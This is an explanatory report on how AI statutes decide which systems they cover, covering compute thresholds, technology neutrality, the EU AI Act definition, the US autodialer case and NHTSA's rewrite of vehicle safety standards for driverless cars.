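# Technology-specific and capability-based definitions in AI law, and how their measures go out of date

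## How a law decides which AI systems it covers

The term artificial intelligence (AI) covers spam filters, chess programs, software that reads X-rays and the large general models behind chatbots, and few legislators want all of these under the same duties. Statutes therefore contain a coverage test, a condition that decides whether a given system or developer must comply. A technology-specific rule names a technique, component or design, while a capability-based definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it was built. Legislators often use something easier to check, such as the amount of computing used to develop a model. Because AI changes faster than legislation, a test that covered the right systems when it was enacted can cover the wrong ones a few years later.

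By August 2026, three US states and the European Union had laws on the most capable general-purpose models, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a survey by the think tank Center for Data Innovation. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition.

### Five kinds of coverage test

The simplest method is to name a technique. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 29B.35.010*, which lets election candidates sue over faked recordings, covers media manipulated with "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". A generative adversarial network is a pair of programs trained against each other, one to make fakes and the other to detect them. The closing words extend the law to fakes made in any other digital way, so naming the technique has little effect on what the law covers.

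Legislators can also base coverage on a technical quantity. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on catastrophic risks from AI, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A capability test depends on what the system can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, with no fixed figure. A developer test depends on the company. SB 53 includes one of these too, reserving its strictest duties for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. A use test depends on what people do with a system, regardless of how it was built. The Center for Data Innovation notes that Colorado's statute on automated decision-making takes this approach.

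In practice, laws mix technical thresholds with capability tests. In the EU, using more than 10^25 operations to train a model raises a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

Training compute and revenue are easy to measure, and they serve as proxies for the danger a model poses, which is hard to measure. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proposed judging any proxy by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, whether a company can tell in advance if it is covered, and whether the proxy will stay accurate over time. They rated compute well on evasion and clarity, but behind a direct test of capabilities on tracking risk and staying accurate, though such a test is harder to define and to measure.

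### How developers make a large model

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of data, much of it public text, and a training program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then refine it, in part through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They then release the model for people to use. Engineers call each run of the finished model inference.

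A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and counting these steps measures how much computing a task used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this count to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is a different quantity. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number the finished model uses when it answers or acts. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, so its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing while working on each question, so training compute is a poorer indicator of what they can do.

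Legislators took an interest in training compute because more of it generally makes a better model. A model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls smoothly as compute rises, but its practical abilities are less closely tied to compute. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped.

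Gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of training compute, further weaken the link between compute and capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research from before 2025 which found that better algorithms improved language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. At that pace, a developer could match an existing model with a tenth of the operations after about two and a half years.

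### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Whether a coverage test works depends on the law's purpose. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, takes the textbook rule "no vehicles in the park" and supposes that its purposes include peace and clean air. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases that do not pose the harm its makers had in mind. The park rule would ban an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise or pollution and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule is under-inclusive where it misses cases that do pose that harm, such as a noisy "hover car" that flies above the park.

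The same can happen to a threshold in an AI law. Suppose a statute covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and four models exist, two dangerous and two harmless. Some years later, algorithmic efficiency has improved tenfold, so developers can build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the operations. Computing has also become cheap, and the makers of a translation model now train it on vastly more data, though it still only translates.

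| Model | Dangerous? | Operations at first | Over the line? | Operations later | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks into computer networks unaided | Yes | 5 × 10^26 | Yes, rightly | 5 × 10^25 | No, wrongly |
| B: gives expert help with making a pathogen | Yes | 2 × 10^27 | Yes, rightly | 2 × 10^26 | Yes, rightly |
| C: translates between languages | No | 2 × 10^25 | No, rightly | 4 × 10^26 | Yes, wrongly |
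| D: sorts customer email | No | 10^24 | No, rightly | 10^24 | No, rightly |

At first the line sorts all four models correctly. Later it misses A, which is under-inclusion, and catches C, which is over-inclusion. Moving the line cannot fix both errors, because lowering it enough to catch A still leaves C covered, and raising it enough to release C also releases both dangerous models.

The makers of C now pay for audits, risk plans and reports that protect nobody, a cost that the Center for Data Innovation likens to a tax. The makers of A are not required to do any of this.

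Some mismatch exists from the start, and legislators usually accept it deliberately to get a rule that people can understand and apply. Bennett Moses argues that mismatch caused by later technology is different in kind, because nobody chose it. The legislators might have worded the rule differently if they had foreseen the bubble car.

### Precise rules and open standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats how much legislators should settle in advance as a question of costs. A rule fixes the content of the law before anyone acts, while a standard leaves a court or agency to work it out afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard would forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave it to later proceedings to determine which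 those are. The list takes more work to write, since someone has to study the chemicals first, but afterwards anyone can easily look up the answer, and more people comply because they know what the law requires. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often, while standards suit situations so varied that few recur.

Rapid change favours standards. Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, put this into a small model. Leaving aside a few terms, legislators choose a level of detail, s, to maximise

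N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

where N is how often the law applies, V its value in each application, ω the rate at which it goes out of date, F the cost of writing it and C the cost of deciding one case. More detail raises V and lowers C, but it also raises F. Fon and Parisi assume that the extra value of detail shrinks as ω grows. It follows that the best level of detail falls when the subject changes faster, and rises when the law applies more often.

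The result about change follows almost directly from the assumption, so the model is better evidence of how the considerations fit together than of how strong each one is in AI. It does suggest that the right level of detail differs between AI laws. The case for detail is weaker for a statute on the largest AI models, which may apply to a handful of companies, than for one on faked recordings, which could apply to anyone with a phone.

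Kaplow also warns against treating rules as permanent. Tax codes are very precise, but legislatures revise them often. A precise rule gives useful guidance in the meantime even if everyone expects it to change.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from principles to rules for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. A principle might be "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. They recommend starting closer to principles, with regulators and third parties closely monitoring how developers comply, and moving toward rules over time. Their stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They concede that anyone who doubts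 these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

The case for precision is stronger for a coverage test than for safety duties, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it before it can comply. This is a good reason for a statute to use a fixed numerical threshold to decide coverage while leaving the duties themselves fairly open.

Open wording can also age badly, because new conditions can stretch it to cover conduct that lawmakers did not have in mind. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts the history of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to certain computers. Congress had hackers in mind. A 1996 amendment extended the Act to practically any machine on the internet, and computers and smartphones then became common. On one plausible reading, an employee who checked private email at work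 against company policy had broken federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in 2021.

### Why statutes change slowly

Lawyers call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem. To amend a statute, legislators must find time, bargain across parties and fit the new text to existing laws. Drawing on decades of US scholarship on "ossification", Dickinson argues that agencies, which make detailed regulations under powers that a statute gives them, are often no quicker. Before a US agency can issue even a routine rule, it must complete layers of analysis, take public comment and prepare for lawsuits, and its lawyers end up drafting the rule with imagined litigation in mind.

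The argument suits Dickinson, who opposes most AI-specific legislation and would leave new harms largely to the general law of fraud, negligence and contract. But Weil and colleagues, who support laws on frontier models, expect the same problem. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and think that any threshold will become obsolete. They point out that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had no way to update its coverage except an adjustment for inflation.

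A threshold written into a statute stays the same until the legislature votes to change it, unless another body has the power to do so. Only the legislature can change the number in SB 53, which requires an annual reassessment that does not itself alter the threshold. The AI Act instead lets the European Commission amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes parts of an EU law under powers granted by that law. The Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds for doing so.

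### Three ways a rule ages

The power to change a number in a law helps only if the number is the problem. Sometimes the law's wording no longer fits the technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but based its wording on digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, and Bennett Moses observes that the Act has brought no compensation for the vast amount that happens there. A law that names one neural network design runs the same risk, and would have to be reworded if the technology changed.

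A threshold can also go out of date while the measure it uses still works. Suppose that in the table above only the dangerous models A and B had changed, and the translation model had stayed at 2 × 10^25 operations. The old threshold would miss A, but a new one at 3 × 10^25 would sort all four models correctly again. An agency with the power to change the threshold could make that correction.

The measure itself can fail. In the American West, some state legislatures wanted to keep land open for cattle, so they let farmers recover for damage by stray animals only if the farmers had put up a proper fence. This protected grazing as long as fences were expensive. Barbed wire made them cheap, farmers enclosed large tracts, and the rule no longer kept the range open, although its wording was still clear. The same problem arises with the four models once the translation model has grown. The number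 of training operations no longer separates the dangerous models from the harmless ones, so the legislature has to find another measure. An agency that can change only the threshold cannot do that for it.

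## Rules that name a technique, and the principle of technology neutrality

When a law's wording stops fitting the technology, it is often because its drafters named a particular technique. The usual advice to avoid this is technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate functions and effects without favouring or naming particular techniques. EU telecommunications law has followed the principle since 2002, and the European Commission invoked it when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires and whether it makes laws last.

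### What makes a rule technology-specific

A rule can be technology-specific in its coverage or in its duties. One way to check is to imagine two products that do the same job with the same effects but work differently inside. If the rule applies to only one of them, or requires something that only one can provide, it is technology-specific. By this test, Washington State's law on faked election recordings is not technology-specific, even though it mentions generative adversarial networks.

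A rule that applies widely can still impose technology-specific duties. Bennett Moses gives the example of a law that requires every vehicle sold to have an anti-lock braking system. The law covers all vehicles, but manufacturers can comply only by fitting one kind of brake. A neutral version would require vehicles to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, and would let manufacturers choose the brake. Regulators call the neutral version a performance standard, and a rule that prescribes the part a design standard.

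Neutrality also depends on what one compares. A statute covering every kind of AI is neutral between neural networks and hand-written logic, but it still treats a loan decision made by AI differently from the same decision made by a bank clerk.

### What people mean by neutrality

Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who call for technology neutrality use the term in several senses. Some mean that the law should treat techniques equally, giving none an advantage over a rival that does the same job. The law can still distinguish between techniques that differ in a way that matters. Bennett Moses suggests, for example, that a law may reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more than unsolicited emails because their costs differ.

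Others use "technology neutrality" to mean that the law should regulate effects and leave the means open, as the stopping-distance rule does. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes a more ambitious version in which the law should also avoid steering innovation, an idea summed up in the slogan that the state should not pick winners.

Neutrality can also mean wording that still works after the technology has changed. Politicians often assume that a law that treats technologies equally and leaves the means open will also last, but Bennett Moses uses the braking example to show that it may not. A car with mediocre brakes and a radar that detects hazards much earlier than a driver could may be just as safe, yet it fails the stopping-distance test. Legislators could write a more general rule requiring cars to avoid harmful collisions with any obstacle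 that comes into view at a given distance. That rule would accommodate the radar, but it would be useless for flying cars. The most general rule, that everyone must act so as to preserve human life, would never go out of date, but manufacturers could not work out from it what to build.

Bennett Moses therefore advises legislators to write a law around the most general goal that still works in practice. That goal can be very general for some subjects, such as market power, where limits can apply to industries that do not exist yet. Vehicle safety laws need much more specific goals and will have to be updated.

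In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) reached a similar compromise. Legislation should be abstract enough to outlast particular technologies, but not so abstract that people can't tell what it requires. The right balance depends on factors such as how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of law and evaluating them periodically.

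### The autodialer

In 1991 the US Congress responded to public anger about telemarketing with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act bans most calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system" to cellphones, emergency lines and hospital rooms, with penalties of up to $1,500 a call. Congress defined such a system as equipment that has the "capacity" both to dial phone numbers and to store or produce them "using a random or sequential number generator". This definition is technology-specific despite the word "capacity", because it covers only equipment that can use one particular technique.

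Congress named random and sequential number generation because a machine that dials at random will sometimes reach an emergency line, and one that dials in sequence can tie up every line of a business whose numbers are consecutive. Telemarketers later turned to predictive dialing, in which software calls or texts chosen customers, often using data about them. These calls can be just as unwelcome, but the software does not need to generate any numbers.

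The definition reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him warnings that someone had tried to log in to one. Its equipment sent the texts automatically to stored numbers. Duguid argued that the words about a number generator applied only to producing numbers, so any equipment that stored numbers and dialed them was an autodialer. The Court unanimously rejected this reading and held that a device had to use a number generator either to store the numbers or to produce them. Facebook's equipment did not use one for either purpose, so it was not an autodialer.

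The Court relied mainly on grammar, but it also considered what each reading would cover. Duguid's reading would have included virtually every modern cellphone. According to Shanor in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, the justices feared that ordinary people would face steep liability for using speed dial or sending automatic replies to texts. The Court's own reading left out the predictive dialing that now dominates telemarketing. After thirty years of technical change, the justices had to choose between severe over-inclusion and severe under-inclusion, because no reading of the words would have covered telemarketers' equipment without also covering everyone's phone.

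Duguid also argued that Congress could not have meant to tie the law to number generators because they were a "senescent technology", one likely to become outdated quickly. The Court replied that even if this was true, it could not rewrite the statute for modern technology. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo complained that the ruling let companies "assault the public" with unwanted calls and texts, VOA reported.

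Another part of the same statute has aged much better. It bans many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that describes what the person answering hears, regardless of how the caller chose the number. The ruling did not affect this ban. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, ruled that the ban covers AI-generated voices, which few people in Congress probably had in mind in 1991.

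### An act named for one kind of neural network

The title of the U.S. *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* suggests that it would age as badly as the autodialer definition. The Act, signed on December 23, 2020, directs two federal science agencies to support research on detecting fake videos, recordings and photos. Its definition of a generative adversarial network requires two competing neural networks.

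Less than five months later, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so that it can turn pure noise into a new picture. It does not need a competing network for training. By the end of 2022, popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion worked this way, and they do not fit the Act's definition.

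This made little difference, because Congress had expected it. Congress found in the Act that generative adversarial networks were unlikely to remain the only technique for making credible deepfakes. The National Science Foundation must support research on "manipulated or synthesized content" in general, with the output of these networks as one example. Most of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's duties extend to "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content". The only duty that names the technique alone requires the institute to ask companies, academics and others what research on measurements and standards they need for examining generative adversarial networks. Read literally, this does not require it to ask about diffusion models, though it was free to do so.

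The Act is a weak test of such wording because it funds research and places no duties on companies. Nobody had money at stake in arguing that a diffusion model fell outside it, whereas telemarketers had strong reason to dispute the definition of an autodialer.

### How the EU defined an AI system

The AI Act places duties on companies, so its definition of an AI system matters more. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 combined a function with a list of techniques. An AI system was software that could pursue objectives set by people by generating outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from an annex, which had three groups:

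- machine learning, including deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers
- approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules that capture what specialists know
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and methods of search and optimisation

The Commission called the definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and it would have had the power to update the list in the annex by delegated act. The definition was still technology-specific, because a program built by a method missing from the annex would have fallen outside the law whatever it did.

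Most critics worried instead that the definition was too broad, because statistical and search methods appear in much ordinary software, including spreadsheets and route planners. Industry groups and the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, wanted a narrower definition, partly for legal certainty. In December 2022 the Council adopted a negotiating text that kept machine learning and the approaches based on logic and knowledge but dropped the statistical group. Supporters of a broad definition replied that a narrow one would leave out existing and future systems that threatened fundamental rights.

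Both sides appealed to neutrality. The Center for Data Innovation complained that the draft violated the principle by covering far more than machine learning that nobody could interpret, the only kind of AI that the Center thought raised new concerns. But a law limited to that kind of AI would have been more technology-specific. The Center wanted the law to treat AI and other software equally, which can conflict with treating different AI techniques equally.

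In June 2023, the European Parliament chose a definition without a list, drawing on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The final text of Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's own revised version. An AI system must be machine-based and designed to operate with some level of autonomy. It may, but need not, adapt after people start using it. It has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers" from its input how to produce an output, which might be a forecast, a text, a piece of advice or a decision, and which can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Meyers and colleagues note that the definition applies whether the ability to infer comes from a framework of logic, labelled examples or trial and error.

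Since nearly all software turns inputs into outputs that affect something, the definition separates AI from other software mainly by the word "infers". AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), an article from a free-market think tank, mocks a similar definition in Colorado's AI law and challenges readers to exclude a light switch from it. That is fairly easy, because a switch does not work out how to produce its output. A credit-scoring formula that a bank has fitted to past loans is a harder case, and one that comes up much more often in business.

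EU legislators tried to clarify the word "infers" in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding in itself. The recital excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. It also names machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge as techniques that allow inference, which keeps part of the old list. An expert system could fit both descriptions, because it relies on logic and knowledge but people write its rules.

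In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They divide it into seven elements and describe several kinds of software that fall outside the Act, even though some can infer in a narrow way. The excluded kinds include basic data processing and simple predictions, such as forecasting a price from its past average. Another example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position with a formula that people wrote, without learning from data. A program that had learned to score positions from millions of games would normally count as AI, even though it might choose the same moves.

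The guidelines therefore bring technique back into the rules, one level below the Act. Meyers and colleagues judge them less technologically neutral than the Act and note that the Commission can revise them regularly. Koops recommended a similar mixture, with an abstract statute and more concrete rules beneath it. This arrangement leaves some uncertainty, because the guidelines do not bind courts and the EU's Court of Justice can still read the definition differently.

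Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley had doubted that such a definition could succeed. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), they argued that nobody, including the experts, had defined robots or AI well, and that progress was making it harder to tell robots from people and from simpler machines. They advised legislators to regulate behavior rather than things ("verbs, not nouns"). Where the law had to single out robots, they wanted courts to decide case by case, using functional criteria. If a written definition was unavoidable, they preferred that regulators write it and keep it temporary.

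This advice suits laws on conduct, such as a ban on using software to buy up concert tickets. It helps less with a duty to test a product before release, because a law that regulates the act of release still has to specify which products it covers.

### ChatGPT and the use-based draft

When ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, the broad definition of an AI system covered it because it used machine learning to generate content. But the way the draft assigned duties to such systems failed.

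The Commission had sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and to place strict requirements on systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. This was technology-neutral because the rules applied however a system worked inside. But the scheme depended on each system having a particular purpose and on one company both developing and selling it. People used ChatGPT for many different things, so regulators could learn little about its risks from its intended purpose. OpenAI could also supply the underlying model to other companies to build their own products on, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

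Meyers and colleagues think the original scheme could conceivably have handled this change by leaving responsibility with whoever offered the finished system. The companies building those systems objected that they could not answer for risks that came from someone else's model, and the model developers said the same about risks that arose only once others used the model. Legislators did not want the two groups blaming each other, and many thought that some risks came from the models themselves, however they were used.

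They added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines mainly by their generality and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act identifies partly by training compute. France, Germany and Italy opposed this two-tier approach, insisting that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Industry groups made a similar complaint.

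They were right that the new rules departed from neutrality, since a purely use-based law would apply regardless of the kind of model behind a product. But without those rules, the Act would have required little of the companies developing the most capable models, so in this case being more specific helped the law keep up with the technology.

The autodialer definition had the opposite effect because it covered only equipment that used a number generator. When telemarketers abandoned number generators, the restriction no longer applied to them. EU legislators, by contrast, placed the rules on general-purpose models alongside the existing rules. If the general-purpose model rules become obsolete, the high-risk rules will still apply to a system that sorts job applications.

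### Does neutrality make better law?

The case for neutrality is that technology changes faster than human interests do. AEI concludes that the law should punish bad outcomes regardless of the means. Killing is already illegal, whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or a machine running AI, so on this view there should be no AI regulation as such. Dickinson, who would also rely mainly on general law, calls the alternative "bespoke but brittle rules".

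However, general law has sometimes been too slow to prevent harm. In the nineteenth century, American courts usually held that railroad workers had accepted the risks of their jobs, so their employers owed them nothing after an accident. By 1890 air brakes and automatic couplers could have prevented many deaths, but the railroads had little incentive to buy them. Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars that year had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made certain safety equipment compulsory and barred railroads that did not use it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk. A general rule that made employers pay for accidents might also have worked, but the existing general rule usually spared them from paying, and it took a statute about particular equipment to correct it.

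General wording can also contain assumptions about technology that nobody notices until they fail. US courts used to admit a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other conditions, it was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records and print them only on request, so many courts had to change the rule.

The EU had a similar problem after it defined an "electronic communications service" in 2002 as a service that consists mainly in conveying signals over a network. The definition mentioned no technology, but it fitted a telephone company that carried its customers' calls itself. Meyers and colleagues describe how services that ran over other companies' internet connections could escape telephone companies' obligations, even when the services did the same job. Telephone companies complained about this for years, until the EU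 changed the definition.

Meyers and colleagues conclude that laws should also avoid assuming which company in a supply chain does what. They would have the AI Act rely more on general duties to share information about risks and less on fixed roles. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, and both have an interest in how the law divides responsibility between model developers and distributors, but the telephone example still supports the general point.

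Technology neutrality also assumes that legislators can find words broad enough to last and clear enough to follow. When they cannot, someone else has to supply the detail. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, among other things, and leaves European standards bodies to work out much of what this means in practice. These bodies are private organisations in which industry has strong influence. Critics object that unelected technical committees are settling questions about fundamental rights.

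Vague wording is also harder on small firms, which may have to guess what will satisfy a regulator. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, observe that any company can understand a rule that requires a particular component. They write that some regulators partly remedy the vagueness by keeping the performance standard and adding examples of technologies that meet it.

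Bennett Moses sees delegation as a benefit because an agency with technical experts can usually update a rule faster than a legislature can. Part of that argument has since weakened in the United States. In 2007 Bennett Moses could point to the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. US agencies can still make rules where a statute gives them the power, but when Congress merely leaves a word vague, judges now decide what it means.

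Techniques that do the same job often pose different risks, contrary to another assumption made by supporters of neutrality. A bank can reject loan applications with a short list of written rules or with a neural network trained on past decisions. An inspector can read the list, but the basis for the network's decisions is spread across a vast number of weights, and the network may have absorbed prejudices from those past decisions. Instead of regulating neural networks, a legislator would usually do better to name the property that causes the problem, for instance by requiring lenders to give accurate reasons for each refusal. Such a rule would cover opaque methods invented later, and would allow neural networks if researchers learned to explain them. This works only if someone can check the property. If nobody can tell whether the reasons a lender gives are the real ones, the technique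 may be the best available proxy.

Finally, the case for neutrality assumes that laws should last. In *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the legal scholar Paul Ohm challenged this assumption for laws that let the police monitor communications. The police can apply a power granted in neutral terms to each new technology, including far more intrusive ones, without any new debate. A power tied to a named technology becomes less useful as people stop using that technology, and the government then has to return to the legislature and justify a new one, much as it would if the law had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date.

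Ohm's argument is strongest for laws that give the state power over people. When such a law goes out of date, the public is protected until legislators act, but companies benefit from the delay if the outdated law was one that restrained them, as telemarketers did after *Duguid*. Most of the AI laws discussed here restrain companies, so Ohm's reasoning gives little support for naming techniques in them. It would apply to a law that allowed the police to use facial recognition.

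Some evidence also suggests that neutral laws do not last as well as their supporters expect. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, examines US copyright law, which has relied on technology-neutral default rules since the 1970s. Congress has still revised it many times, and it has applied inconsistently to technologies that do essentially the same thing. Greenberg proposes that legislators write for the technologies they know, with some neutrality within each field, and let courts and agencies decide whether and how the law applies to new ones. But copyright is only one field, and it is heavily lobbied, so neutral drafting may not be the main reason for the revisions. Some technology-specific parts of copyright law, such as the Audio Home Recording Act, have fared no better.

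## Safety rules that assume a human driver or software that does not change

A rule can become a barrier to AI without naming any technique, because its drafters described the machines they knew. US vehicle safety standards describe cars with a human driver, and US medical device law was developed for products that do not change after a regulator reviews them. Regulators in both fields are trying to remove these outdated assumptions while keeping the protections that came with them.

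### Standards written for a driver

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and do not need approval before selling them, but they generally may not sell a vehicle that fails to meet any applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards. In a multiyear research project, NHTSA examined how 81 of them could apply to self-driving vehicles. Each standard below assumes a driver in some way.

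| Standard | What it takes for granted | NHTSA's response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gear display (No. 102) | A driver who might select the wrong gear | Change proposed in March |
| Windshield defrosting and wiping (103, 104) | A driver looking through the windshield | Change proposed in March |
| Tire information label (110) | A driver's side of the car | Change proposed in April |
| Brakes (135) | A driver's foot on the main brake, and a hand or foot on the parking brake | Change proposed in June |
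| Lighting (108) | A steering wheel that switches off the turn signal as it rotates back | Change proposed in October |
| Mirrors and rearview display (111) | A driver who needs to see behind | Change planned |
| Controls and displays (101), stability control (126) | A driver who steers and reads the dashboard | Change planned |

Federal standards require some driver controls but not others. NHTSA confirmed to Cannon that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, 2026), so a driverless car may leave out that pedal but not the brake pedal. *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (Axios, 2026) reported that steering wheels were "still required for now" in July. Part of that requirement is indirect, as with the turn signals.

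### Exemptions for 2,500 vehicles a year

A company that wants to sell a car without a brake pedal can add one, wait for NHTSA to change the standard, or apply for a temporary exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four legal grounds for an exemption: complying would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship, the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature, the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and find that an exemption would serve the public interest. On every ground except hardship, the law limits a manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12-month period, and the exemption lasts up to two years at a time.

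Amazon-owned Zoox makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. On August 22, 2025, it applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards, arguing that the vehicle was as safe overall as one that meets them, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption more than eleven months later, effective from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. Before this exemption, Zoox could run its vehicles only under a separate one for research and demonstrations. It can now charge passengers, but it can put at most 5,000 vehicles on the road over the two years.

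That is enough for a taxi service in a few cities but far too few for mass production. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to raise the limit in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A House bill in 2026 proposed 90,000. The limit had not changed when Zoox received its exemption.

Tesla, by contrast, has not asked for an exemption for the Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that the company expects the government to remove the rules that block the car, and plans to self-certify it.

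### How NHTSA is rewriting the standards

NHTSA began with the crash-protection rules. These had separate requirements for the driver, whose airbag was in the steering wheel, and for the front passenger. In a car without a steering wheel, it was unclear which requirements applied to the seat where the driver would normally sit. NHTSA proposed applying the passenger requirements for frontal crashes to that seat, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. The final rule of March 2022 updated 13 standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. It also excluded vehicles designed to carry no people, such as small delivery vehicles.

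The old wording served a purpose, because people in the front of a car need a cabin that has passed a crash test. NHTSA's 2022 rule kept that protection but stopped tying it to the steering wheel. The rule did not change the standards on brakes, wipers and mirrors, so Zoox still needed an exemption four years later.

The rule also defined "manually operated driving controls", a term the later proposals depend on, as controls that an occupant can use to steer the vehicle or manage its speed continuously, whether or not anyone is using them. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would no longer require the gear display in vehicles without such controls. The display exists to stop drivers from mistaking which gear they are in, so it serves no purpose where nobody can make that mistake. A self-driving car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals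 would still need the display.

The brake standard is harder to update because it combines a design rule, which requires a foot pedal, with a performance rule, which sets a maximum stopping distance. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA proposes to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls but keep the same maximum stopping distance. Since there would be no pedal to press, testers would measure the distance from the moment the driving system sends its electronic command to brake.

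The parking brake shows how much work it can take to update a hardware requirement. The current standard requires a parking brake that works by friction, because early regulators thought it might have to stop the car if the main brakes failed. NHTSA considers that reason obsolete and would drop the requirement. The brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, facing uphill or downhill, and stay engaged by purely mechanical means. Deleting every mention of hardware would have removed the mechanical requirement too, and a brake that needed electricity to stay engaged could release the car in a power failure.

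The old windshield wiper rule protected the driver's view of the road. A car without a driver may not need a clear windshield, but its cameras and other sensors still have to work in rain and snow. Exempting these cars from the rule would not ensure that, so a full replacement would have to cover the sensors the driving system uses to see the road.

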